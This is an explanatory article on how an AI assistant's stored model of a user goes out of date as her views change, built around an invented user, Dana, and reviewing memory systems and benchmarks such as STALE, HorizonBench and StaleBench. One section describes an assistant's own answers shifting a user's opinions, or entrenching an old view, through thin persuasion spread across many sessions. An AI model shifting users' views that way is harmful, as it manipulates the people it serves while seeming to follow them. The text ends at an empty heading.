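# Keeping an AI assistant's model of a user in step with the user's changing views

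## What a user model is and how it falls out of step with the user

A user model is the information a computer system stores or infers about a particular user and uses to shape its answers. In an AI assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives), the user model may cover the user's job, the languages she reads, her preferred answer length and her position on a political question. It saves her from repeating this information in every conversation. But the user model goes out of date because, over months, people change jobs, learn things and revise their opinions, and few think to tell the assistant.

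Researchers define the term "user model" differently. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as retained information about the user that the system uses to make decisions. This information may be selected records, a readable profile, a list of attributes or a learned embedding (a string of numbers that people cannot interpret). The paper distinguishes a user model from memory, which carries information from one interaction to the next. A system may store a preference in memory but never retrieve it, or retrieve it and give the same answer it would have given anyway. An out-of-date entry therefore does harm only when it affects an answer, and correcting the entry does not help if the answer draws on something else. A wider definition of a user model also includes what the model infers while responding, which can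 be just as wrong about the user.

### Where a user model lives

The simplest place to keep a user model is the text of the current conversation. The user's earlier messages are still there word for word, with their hedges and context, but the system stops using them when the conversation ends unless it saves something.

Memory is the part of the user model that the system stores between conversations, as separate entries, a running summary or the past chats themselves. ChatGPT and Claude both offer a version of it. An entry is usually much shorter than the conversation it came from. Li and colleagues distinguish compression, which limits how much of the history reaches a later decision, from abstraction, which moves from single events to broader information such as a preference or a routine. Abstraction is riskier for a user who changes her mind, because it turns something she said one day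 into a general description of her.

The third place is the language model itself, as it answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes "implicit personalization", in which a model infers a user's background from subtle cues in the prompt and adjusts its response. It also reviews research that found stereotyped answers once a model had inferred a user's race, gender, age or income. How the model does this internally is less clear. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and these recovered a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98 on the same task for a classifier that used no language model and saw only the frequencies of short word and letter sequences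 in the conversation. The probes may have picked up only cues in the wording, so their accuracy doesn't establish that Llama has an internal user model, though the comparison doesn't rule one out.

The conversation, stored memory and the model's inferences go out of date in different ways. A conversation is rarely long enough for the user to change her mind during it. Most problems start in memory, because it persists after the conversation ends. The model makes new inferences each time, but if the system has just added an old memory entry to its context, it bases them on that entry.

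Much work on user profiles assumes that users don't change. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a large family of methods that model users by relatively stable traits and long-term preferences that stay informative across contexts. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) objects that the word "profile" implies stability, and asks which parts of a representation should count as stable and which as contextual. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming a static profile and a definite goal works within a single session but fails over months, as a user's circumstances, personality and higher-level goals shift.

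### Dana, and what can change

Dana, an invented user, tells her assistant in January that she opposes nuclear power and asks for help with campaign letters. The assistant helps and stores an entry recording her opposition. In May she takes a job at a grid operator, a company that runs the high-voltage network and keeps supply matched to demand. Over the summer she makes three remarks somewhat favorable to nuclear power, two of them in phrases the assistant had used. In September she asks for a briefing for a town meeting.

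A stance is what a user currently believes, values or prefers on some matter. If Dana no longer holds her January stance, it is a superseded view. "Opposes nuclear power" is a poor description of a stance because it does not separate the beliefs, values and preferences that might have changed.

Her opposition may rest on a factual belief that evidence can correct, such as how often reactors fail. If the belief is wrong, the assistant should give her the evidence whichever side she is on, so learning that she has dropped it changes where an explanation starts but not its content. Or her opposition may rest on a value that accident statistics can't refute, such as the view that it is wrong to leave waste for people not yet born to look after. Philosophers, as Mitchell and colleagues note, treat values as abstract principles that guide long-term decisions, and behavioural scientists have separate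 scales for measuring them. Because a value bears on so many later requests, a mistaken change to the assistant's record of it can affect many responses, which is a reason to want strong evidence before making one.

The assistant can adopt Dana's preference for letters under a page at once and drop it just as quickly, and a mistake only means she has to send one more message. Her new job at a grid operator is a circumstance, which the assistant should record as she reports it without inferring her opinion of reactors, since people who work for grid operators disagree about them too. If she writes one evening that she is sick of campaigners, that may be only a mood, so the assistant should answer tactfully that evening and not save the remark to memory.

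### A state that nobody observes

The assistant has to infer Dana's stance from what she says. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) describes long-term memory as tracking a hidden state. A user's state at time t consists of the current values of many attributes (the paper lists 104, from health and commuting to political leaning). The assistant can't see this state change, and each message gives partial, noisy evidence about a few of the attributes. The idea comes partly from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and each step produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the state. For Dana, the state is her stance on nuclear power in each month from January onward, and the signals are one declaration and three remarks.

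Even well-built software gets poor evidence of what a user currently thinks. People open a conversation when they need something, so an assistant can go a long time without learning anything about their views on a given subject. What they write depends on their goals, emotions and attention as well as their views. An engineer who says the power network would be hard to run without a certain reactor may be endorsing nuclear power or describing her week at work. A later remark can also make an earlier one invalid without denying it, which Chao and colleagues call implicit conflict.

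The time between a user's remarks is also evidence. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of distress ten times. In one conversation, this may be curiosity about a topic, but across ten weekly sessions with about the same amount of text, it may point to something more serious. Dana's three remarks likewise mean more spread over a summer than they would in one evening, and an assistant whose memory discards dates can't tell the two cases apart.

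If the assistant can only have evidence about a stance, it should hold its conclusions with varying degrees of confidence. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores each memory item as a short claim about the user with a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which later evidence raises or lowers. The hidden-state picture simplifies the problem by assuming that the user has a definite stance, but Dana may be undecided. Chao and colleagues also concede that real users can drift gradually, without any single remark marking the change.

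### Two errors that trade against each other

A genuine change is a lasting change in a user's stance, rather than a mood, a hypothetical or loose wording. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system caused the change. An assistant that works from partial evidence can make two errors about genuine change. A missed update occurs when it continues to treat a view as current after the user has replaced it. For example, Dana has come to support nuclear power, but in September the assistant gives her another set of arguments against it. A false update occurs when the assistant records a change that hasn't happened, as when Dana was only passing on shop talk and the assistant briefs her as a supporter.

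A stricter rule for updating the record prevents more false updates but misses more real changes. As an invented example, suppose a user whose views haven't changed still makes a remark that seems to contradict the record in one out of five conversations, while a user whose views have changed does so in three out of five. The assistant has three independent conversations and updates the record once it has counted enough of these remarks.

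| Contrary remarks needed | False updates, among users who have not changed | Missed updates, among users who have |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 6% |
| Two | 10% | 35% |
| Three | 1% | 78% |

Rules further down the table make fewer false updates but miss more real changes. No rule avoids both errors entirely, because users who have changed their views and users who haven't can produce the same evidence. More evidence can help. With six conversations and a rule of three remarks, the false update rate is about 10 per cent and the missed update rate about 18 per cent, compared with 10 and 35 per cent for the middle row. But this takes three more conversations, and if the user had already changed her view, the assistant may have relied on the old one in each of them.

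Zhong and colleagues make the general argument that the best thresholds for revising a belief depend on the user. Their system's thresholds trade the false-update rate against the missed-update rate, and how much harm each error does varies between users. Their evidence for this is limited. When they let the thresholds vary with how steady each user's record had been, accuracy on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long dialogues, rose from 73.6 to 74.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The gain is small, and overall accuracy does not show which of the errors became rarer.

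### The assistant's own words come back

Each remark in the table counts as fresh evidence about the user. Two of Dana's three remarks may not be, because they use the assistant's phrases. Dana draws on the assistant's answers in her next remarks, the system records those remarks, and the record shapes the assistant's later answers.

If Dana repeats the assistant's phrasing, she may have borrowed a convenient wording and kept her view. The assistant would then be updating its model of her wrongly, by counting its own words as evidence about her. Or its answers may have persuaded her, in which case her view has changed and the assistant helped to change it. Her remark can be identical in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by others reporting that conversations with language models can alter users' opinions and shift their goals, and they argue that persuasion spread thinly across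 many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. This is second-hand evidence that the loop is possible, and it includes no estimate of how strong the loop would be for someone like Dana.

The same loop can preserve an old view. With the January entry in memory, the assistant keeps supplying arguments against nuclear power. Dana is busy and uses them, and the system counts that as confirmation of the entry. *PreCoMem* describes a memory that raises an entry's confidence whenever the user's remarks agree with it. Such a memory seems vulnerable to this loop unless it discounts agreement prompted by the assistant's own answers.

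### What September requires

By September the assistant has a declaration eight months old, a change of job, three remarks of uneven worth and a request that does not settle where Dana now stands. Writing the briefing means settling the following, deliberately or by default:

- whether her view has changed at all, and how much three remarks and a new job weigh against one plain declaration;
- what to do with the January entry, which the assistant could keep, replace, date or mark as doubtful;
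- how far the briefing should draw on any record of her views, and how to use the record without simply telling her what she is presumed to think;
- which Dana to serve, if the campaigner of January and the grid employee of September would want different briefings;
- how much of the lean in her summer remarks came from the assistant's own answers;
- whether to ask her, and how to put the question without suggesting the reply.

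The people who build the assistant cannot observe Dana's stance either, so it is hard for them to find out whether the assistant got any of this right.

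## Recognising that a user's view has changed

An explicit statement is the strongest evidence that a user has changed her mind, and it deserves much more weight than silence, which is the weakest. A changed pattern of requests ranks second, and a life event that makes a change more likely ranks third.

### From plain statements to silence

If a user, Dana, wrote that she used to oppose nuclear power but had come round to it, the assistant would learn both that her view had changed and what it had become. It could still misread her, since she might be drafting a speech for a colleague, or mean only that existing reactors should stay open. Giving a reason makes her statement firmer, because "I read the accident figures and I was wrong" is hard to mistake for a mood. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a test that uses long dialogues in which users' opinions shift, logs the new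 facts in each conversation to separate revisions that rest on evidence from those that don't. Even good evidence of a change may not alter what a model does. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and found that acting on the old preference was still the main strategy in 52 per cent of replies that followed a revision.

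Requests are weaker evidence of a changed view because they have more possible explanations. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants over long user histories, instructs the model that writes those histories to show a new preference through repeated related actions and a dropped one through waning interest or rejection. These rules are for simulated users and don't establish how reliably real people give such signs. Suppose Dana stops asking for campaign letters and starts asking how reactors help to keep the grid's voltage steady. Her job is enough to explain the change. *Beyond Static Profiles*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues, distinguishes stable preferences from situational ones, which depend on context, and a request made at work may reflect only the situation.

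A life event makes a change of view more likely but doesn't show that one has happened. Dana's new job gives her new colleagues and new facts about electricity supply, which could soften or harden her opposition.

A user's silence is the weakest evidence of whether her view has changed. If Dana doesn't mention nuclear power from February to May, she may still oppose it or may have lost interest, and the assistant can't tell which. But views also become more likely to have changed as time passes. If one person in a hundred changed her mind on the subject each month (an invented rate), about 8 per cent would have done so after eight months, whether or not they mentioned it. The assistant should therefore be a little less confident in an old entry than in a fresh one, even when no later remark contradicts it.

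### How often life events change preferences

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks in *HorizonBench* to measure how life events affect preferences. The participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, each time rating 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, daily routine and risk on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do before the following survey, named six of their own preferences that could shift as a result, and gave each one a rating. About two weeks later, they said whether the plan had gone ahead and scored those six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

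All six ratings were available from both surveys for 470 events that had taken place or were underway. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that definition, 17.5 per cent of the events changed preferences (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9), and the ratings that moved did so by an average of 3.64 points.

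The figure of 17.5 per cent is the share of life events after which several preferences moved a long way, out of six that the participant had picked because the event might affect them. It is not the chance that any one preference changes after an event. On average 2.61 of the six moved that far in those events, and these ratings make up about 8 per cent of all the ratings that participants had tied to an event. The chance that a single rating moves that far must be somewhat higher, because the definition leaves out events after which only one rating moved, or all six. The share of events also depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 69.6 per cent if a move of one point is enough and falling to 6.6 per cent if the moves must reach four points.

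The figure also doesn't show that the events caused the shifts. People rarely give identical ratings twice, and the calculation doesn't account for how many would have shifted by three points in two uneventful weeks. Two weeks is also too short to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. The sample was narrow, with 159 of the 160 participants under 40 and 87 per cent reporting jobs in data annotation or AI training. The study didn't measure political positions, which may well be steadier than a taste for new restaurants. It supports only the modest conclusion that Dana's new job alone is not a reason to rewrite the assistant's record of her view, since large shifts across several related preferences followed a minority of events, even among preferences that people expected to be affected.

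### Giving recent remarks more weight

A simple way to follow a changing user is to average her remarks and count the recent ones more heavily. Suppose the assistant scores each remark on nuclear power from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). An exponential moving average updates its estimate after every remark:

new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × new remark

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and each update multiplies the influence of everything earlier by β. If a user changes her view completely and all her later remarks reflect the change, the share of it still missing from the estimate after n remarks is β to the power n. With β at 0.9, the estimate has absorbed 65 per cent of the change after ten remarks. With β at 0.5, it has absorbed 97 per cent after five, but one stray remark also moves it halfway to that remark's score.

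Dana's case shows how much depends on this choice. If her January declaration scores −1 and each of her three summer remarks scores an invented +0.3, a β of 0.9 gives a final estimate of −0.65, and the assistant still treats her as an opponent. A β of 0.5 gives +0.14, slightly in favour, which could describe either someone who is undecided or a convert whose old view still lowers the average. The formula also ignores the dates of the remarks.

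Commercial assistants already use recency in a looser way. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*, ChatGPT decides which saved memories to keep prominent by how recently and how often the user mentions something. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. Ranking by topic makes a hobby the user has dropped less prominent, but it wouldn't necessarily do the same for a view she has reversed. If Dana talks about reactors every week at work, the subject stays prominent, and an entry recording that she opposes them could stay prominent too.

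A system can detect a possible change in a user's view by comparing a slow average with a fast one. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) combines an exponential moving average, which reacts slowly, with a sliding window, which averages only the last few turns and reacts quickly. The system's working estimate is a weighted mix of the two, and a wide gap between them suggests that something has changed. The method divides this gap by a measure of how much the two averages normally vary, so an erratic user has to produce a bigger gap. When the result passes a threshold, the system can rewrite the instructions it gives to the language model.

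The paper's example is a five-turn dialogue in which a user first wants short jokes and then a thorough explanation of quantum computing. The system scores the user's preferred reply length at 0.18, 0.16, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.69 over the five turns. With a two-turn window and β at 0.9 (settings invented here for illustration), the gap is under 0.01 at the second turn, 0.10 at the third and 0.32 at the fourth. The alarm works, but it has detected a new task, and the same user may want jokes again tomorrow.

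The method tracks five features of style: tone, length, emotional tone, information density and formality. It doesn't track opinions. It also takes length and density from the assistant's own replies, so a system that has been writing long answers may treat them as the user's preference.

Sun and colleagues tested their method mainly on LoCoMo, the set of questions about long dialogues, by adding it to four existing memory systems running on small language models. They scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer. The clearest gains came on questions about time. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a memory system called A-MEM, the overlap score F1 rose from 17.6 to 23.2. But these questions don't test whether the system noticed a changed preference, and one of the paper's comparisons suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on tracking change. When Sun and colleagues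 replaced the moving estimate with a fixed one, averaged over the first five turns, the style instructions never changed, yet three of the four memory systems kept slightly more than half of their improvement on these questions.

To handle stray remarks, Zhong and colleagues' memory system, *PreCoMem*, attaches a confidence weight to each claim about the user and scores each new message by how far it departs from the claims it has retrieved. It discounts the score if the retrieval was unfocused. Low scores count as support for the existing claims and high scores as contradiction. A message in between produces a tentative claim, with a confidence of 0.50 to 0.70, which becomes established only if further support lifts its confidence to 0.80. Without support, a tentative claim about the user's traits or mood loses about half its confidence in five turns and nearly all of it in ten. Established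 claims don't fade in this way, so the system doesn't discard something the user has plainly said just because later messages don't mention it.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on five invented users, each with a 350-turn dialogue in which the user reverses an attitude and also makes irrelevant remarks containing the same keywords. After the reversal, their system settled at 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent when they removed the waiting stage. Because the same team wrote both the dialogues and the system, the results are better evidence that the waiting stage helps than that the system outperforms its rivals.

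### Bayes' rule on Dana's summer

A moving average responds only to remarks and has no place for Dana's new job. Bayes' rule can combine the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the user has changed her view than if she hasn't.

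The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, given Dana's new job, the assistant estimates a 0.15 probability that she has come to support nuclear power, before it considers anything she has said. Suppose also that her three remarks are independent, and that each is three times as likely to come from a supporter as from an opponent. The starting odds are 0.15 divided by 0.85, or 0.18. The first remark triples them to 0.53, which is a probability of 0.35. For comparison, the second row of the table starts from 0.02, as if nothing in Dana's life had changed.

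| Starting probability | After one remark | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The same three remarks make a change of view probable in one case and leave it unlikely in the other. An assistant that ignores the job will probably miss a real change, and one that reads too much into it will often infer changes that haven't happened. Li and colleagues' survey measured something else, so it can't supply the starting figure.

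The most doubtful assumption here is that Dana's remarks are independent. Two of them repeat the assistant's phrases, and if those two carry no information about her view, the calculation gives 0.35.

The assistant should also count the conversations in which Dana could have made such a remark and didn't. Suppose supporters make such a remark in three out of five conversations about electricity and opponents in one out of five, which gives the ratio of three used above. A conversation without one is then half as likely from a supporter (two in five) as from an opponent (four in five), so it halves the odds. If Dana had six conversations about electricity and made her remarks in three of them, the probability would end at 0.37 instead of 0.83. A system that saves only striking remarks lacks the evidence needed to make this correction.

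An explicit statement outweighs all of this. If users who had changed their minds were 200 times more likely to say so plainly than users who hadn't, such a statement alone would raise even the 0.02 starting probability to 0.80.

To get trustworthy likelihood ratios for a real assistant, developers would have to estimate them from users whose changes of view they could verify, and such data are scarce. The calculation is still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the evidence or on the starting assumption, but it doesn't determine how sure the assistant must be before it acts. Myakala and colleagues found the familiar trade-off in seven models, most from 2024. Those that personalised aggressively were poor at resisting drift in the user's opinions, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes.

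### How HorizonBench tests the inference

Li and colleagues used the survey of 160 people to help design a test of language models. Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so their generator first sets what a simulated user prefers over six months, and language models then write conversations to match. The generator links related preferences, such as diet and choice of restaurant, and gives each life event a 0.15 probability of changing two to five of them together, a value within the survey's confidence interval. When a change occurs, the user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, which later conversations may reveal.

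In September, one simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, writes about a break-up and wants comforting stories. By late November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model being tested reads her history and has to pick the most suitable of five replies. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while another tells her an uplifting story.

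Whenever a preference has changed and the history contains its old value, one of the test's four wrong replies reflects that value. A model that has lost the user's preference altogether should spread its errors evenly and pick the old value in about 25 per cent of its wrong answers. A higher share suggests that the model has retained the earlier preference and failed to update it.

The finished test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns. The 25 models tested ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. The models averaged 26.3 per cent, and ten scored below the 20 per cent that random guessing would give.

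Scores fall below chance because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed each candidate question to five models without the user's full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Models tend to favour the same replies to a nervous speaker. The filter removes the questions on which the favoured reply is right, so a model that chooses that reply without using the history does worse than random guessing on those that remain. Five models guessing independently at random would all have been wrong on about 33 per cent of the candidates. Only 9.4 per cent survived, so the correct reply must often have been recognisable without the history. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The raw scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail a real user, and comparisons within the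 test are more informative.

All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1 per cent answered correctly against 27.9), with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.2. Models answered about 72 per cent of the questions wrongly even when the preference had stayed the same, so most of their errors on this test come from failing to find the relevant preference in a long history, or to apply it, rather than from the change.

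The choice of wrong answers gives firmer support to the idea that models fail to update, though less than the overall average suggests. The old value made up 29.2 per cent of wrong answers on average, and more than 25 per cent for every model tested. But the share depends heavily on which of three language models wrote the histories. It was 38.2 per cent for histories written by OpenAI's o3, compared with 25.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, which is about what evenly spread errors would produce. The o3 questions make up less than a quarter of the test but account for nearly all of the excess over an even spread.

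Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer the new preference from the event. For each of 60 questions, they showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority picked the intended new value 86.7 per cent of the time, where chance would give 20 per cent. The annotators had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference was in question and that they were choosing its value after the event. An assistant that hears about a new job must first decide whether any preference has changed.

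### One added sentence

When a history is long, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to find the evidence or failed to draw the conclusion from it. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues therefore kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event and any that later expressed the new preference. They gave the shortened histories to two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and what it is now.

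| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help either model. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, which suggests that both had the evidence but often failed to infer the change from it. Most histories in real use won't contain such a sentence, and the implicit conflicts that Chao and colleagues study in *STALE* are difficult for the same reason.

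The case is stronger for Astra than for Argon. A model might benefit from the added sentence by matching its words to one of the replies, so Li and colleagues also tried a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it. Astra still gained 16.9 points and Argon 6.7. They also inserted a sentence about clearing out an email inbox as a control, which barely changed Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, for no obvious reason. Part of Argon's improvement may therefore have little to do with what the sentence said. Astra still answered half the questions wrongly after the user had stated her new preference outright.

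The length of the history does not seem to be the only difficulty, since searching it for relevant passages did not help. Li and colleagues tested five models on changed preferences, replacing the full history with ten turns chosen by keyword search, by similarity of meaning or by recency. Every method lowered every model's score. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40.3 and 42.8 per cent, and answering with the old value became a more common error.

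The search fails because the relevant passage doesn't resemble the question. When the restaurant owner asks for encouragement before a debate, a keyword search looks for talk of debates and encouragement, and her account of the fire contains neither. Across the test, keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, whereas picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent.

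An assistant could avoid this search by working out what an event implies when the user first mentions it and saving the conclusion. Li and colleagues also tested a version of this: they told Astra and Argon to read the relevant conversations, write notes of up to 400 words recording any preference that had changed and why, and then answer from the notes. Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Argon 42.0, both lower than when they answered from the conversations themselves, and Argon chose the old preference more often.

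## Revising the stored record after a change

When an assistant suspects that something about a user has changed, it has four choices for the old entry in its memory. Suppose the entry records that she cycles to work. If she only complains about the rain, the assistant should keep the entry. If she says she now takes the bus, it should replace the entry. If she mentions selling her only bicycle, it can mark the entry as past without knowing how she travels now. If she mentions a new office on the far side of the city, it can mark the current value as unknown, because she may or may not still cycle. A system that can only keep or replace entries has to guess in the last two cases.

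### What each way of storing a change loses

A system that overwrites old values keeps one value for each fact. Its memory stays small and consistent, but the old value is lost, and a mistaken update destroys a correct entry. A system that appends keeps every statement, but the language model that reads the memory has to work out which one is current. A system that keeps dated versions stores old and new values with the time each one held. This preserves the order of changes, but it takes more space and helps only if the dates are correct and included in what the model reads.

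*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured these drawbacks on 892 facts about public figures and organisations, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Each fact changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, and the correct dates came from Wikidata. The tested systems received the facts as sentences in chronological order and then had to find the current value. The results cover 468 of the facts.

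A system that stored everything and searched by similarity of meaning put an out-of-date sentence first for 53 per cent of the questions. The old and new sentences both name Sagan, so they match a question about Sagan about equally well. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current sentence first 92.5 per cent of the time, but it did not reliably improve the answers that language models gave from the top five results. Accuracy fell from 55.8 to 32.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B and rose only from 61.1 to 67.7 per cent for GLM-4.6.

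To find out why, Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first sentence for every question. One had overwritten the old values, while the other had kept them, so old versions could fill its other four places.

| What the memory did | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates shown | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrote old values | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
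| Kept every version | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |

The old versions did serious harm only when they were undated. With the year added to each sentence, a memory that kept every version worked almost as well as one that overwrote the old ones. This is a strong argument for dated versions, but it only partly applies to opinions. In this data the newest value is always the current one, whereas a user's newest remark about politics may be a joke or reflect a mood. Murshed leaves out cases where it is unclear whether a statement replaces an earlier one, and such cases are common with opinions.

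Overwriting also requires the system to recognise that two sentences are about the same fact. A system that matched names exactly ranked the current value first for 97.2 per cent of questions when every sentence gave the person's full name, but for only 16.9 per cent when later sentences used short forms, such as a surname alone. Opinions are probably even harder to match, since a user can express the same view twice in almost entirely different words.

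A language model that edits old entries may also delete unrelated ones. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the method worked very well. With the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, it deleted facts about people who weren't mentioned in the new sentence, and for 13 per cent of the questions the results contained no version of the relevant fact.

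### How Mem0 and Zep handle old entries

Mem0 and Zep, two widely used memory systems, revise their records differently. Mem0 extracts short memories from a conversation. In its published design, a language model decides whether to add each new memory, use it to update an existing one, or delete an existing one in response. Zep builds a temporal knowledge graph, a network of people, things and the dated relations between them. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as invalid but keeps it.

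Murshed ran both on 150 facts and found that installed software can differ from its published design. Version 2.0.11 of Mem0 lacked the step that compares a new memory with existing ones. Neither of the two versions tested returned dates with its memories, so a model couldn't use them to settle a contradiction. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and put the current fact first for only 34.7 per cent of questions. When Murshed changed the search to favour valid facts, the figure rose to 83.3 per cent. The sample is small and the results may not hold for other versions, but marking an entry as past achieves little if the search doesn't use the mark.

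### Why keep a view the user has dropped

People go back to old views and habits. If the assistant deleted the earlier entry, it has to learn the preference again and can't tell that the user held it before. A user may also ask how or why her opinion changed, and an assistant that stores only her latest position can't answer. If the assistant recorded a change that never happened, it needs the old entry to undo its mistake.

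A system can go further and store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory that keeps ordinary facts alongside "transition records". Each record contains the old preference, the new one, the type of change, a reason and the date the new preference began. The system sorts incoming messages by topic and treats a message as a possible change if it fits an established topic but mentions unfamiliar things. After five such messages, a language model compares them with up to ten earlier facts and records any change it finds. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves related facts, then follows links from those facts to transition records, and from one record to the next, as long as they remain relevant.

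In one test case, a user has taken up travel journaling again, and the model must identify how her attitude to travel developed. When it was given only retrieved facts, such as her new journal and her anxiety about organising trips, it chose the wrong history. A record that she had gone from enjoying travel planning to finding it stressful supplied the missing first stage, and the model correctly answered that she had liked travel, then disliked it, then liked it again.

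TransMem's overall gains are modest. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about simulated users whose preferences change, it beat the best rival memory system by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model (Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-27B) and the length of the history. With the longer histories, a version that retrieved only facts, without the transition records, scored about two points lower than the full system. The developers chose TransMem's settings using 257 of the 475 questions in the shorter version of the test, so its scores there may be somewhat inflated.

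The original conversations were a better source than the stored records for questions about how a user had changed. When Qwen3.5-27B read the longer histories in full, it answered 77.7 per cent of the questions about how a preference had developed, compared with 62.3 per cent with TransMem. For questions about why a preference had changed, the figures were 89.2 and 70.9 per cent. TransMem did better across all question types combined (64.7 against 59.6 per cent) and needs far less text for each answer. An assistant could therefore use short records for everyday requests and return to the old conversations when a user asks about her history.

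Transition records also make it easy to store a plausible error. GPT-4o judged 197 of 200 sampled records valid, but it saw only the records, not the conversations behind them. It could check whether the two preferences differed and the reason was plausible, but not whether the user had changed. All three rejected records described someone who had stopped doing something without taking up anything else. A format designed to record a new preference doesn't represent such a change well, though people often drop an interest without replacing it.

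### Changes that the user never states

Dates and versions help once the system has identified which entry a new remark affects, but often the remark doesn't mention the old entry. Chao and colleagues distinguish two forms of this implicit conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and months later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland, without saying that she has left Seattle. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another. A user who cycles to work every day breaks her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. She doesn't mention cycling, so the assistant has to infer that it should stop planning bicycle commutes.

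The broken leg also shows why deletion is a poor default. The cycling entry won't apply for some weeks, but the user may well start cycling again after that, so the assistant should mark the entry as inactive in a way it can later undo.

STALE, the test that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, contains 400 scenarios, half of each form. Each scenario hides the old remark and the new one among 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. It then puts three kinds of question, 1,200 in total:

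- a direct question about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as one for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request that mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best plain language model, got 55.2 per cent right overall, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7 per cent. On co-referential conflicts, Gemini recognised 92 per cent of the changes when asked directly, but resisted only 30 per cent of requests built on the old fact. On propagated conflicts, it recognised 69 per cent and resisted 14 per cent. So if a user phrases a request in terms of her old situation, perhaps out of habit, a model may ignore a change that it would have acknowledged if she had asked about it.

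These scores measure how often a system misses a real change, but not how often it doubts a fact that still holds. All 400 scenarios contain a real change, and the marking rules accept an answer to the direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. An assistant that doubted everything in its memory would do well on those questions but be tiresome to use. Some of the expected inferences are also bold. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the system should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, although a trip to Arizona would also explain the scorpion.

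The grading seems reliable. A smaller Gemini model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8 per cent of a sample of 240. On the ordinary requests, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people had accepted and passed none that they had rejected, so the scores for unprompted use may be slightly too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-scoring model, drafted the questions before people reviewed them, which may have helped it.

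### New evidence that didn't govern the answer

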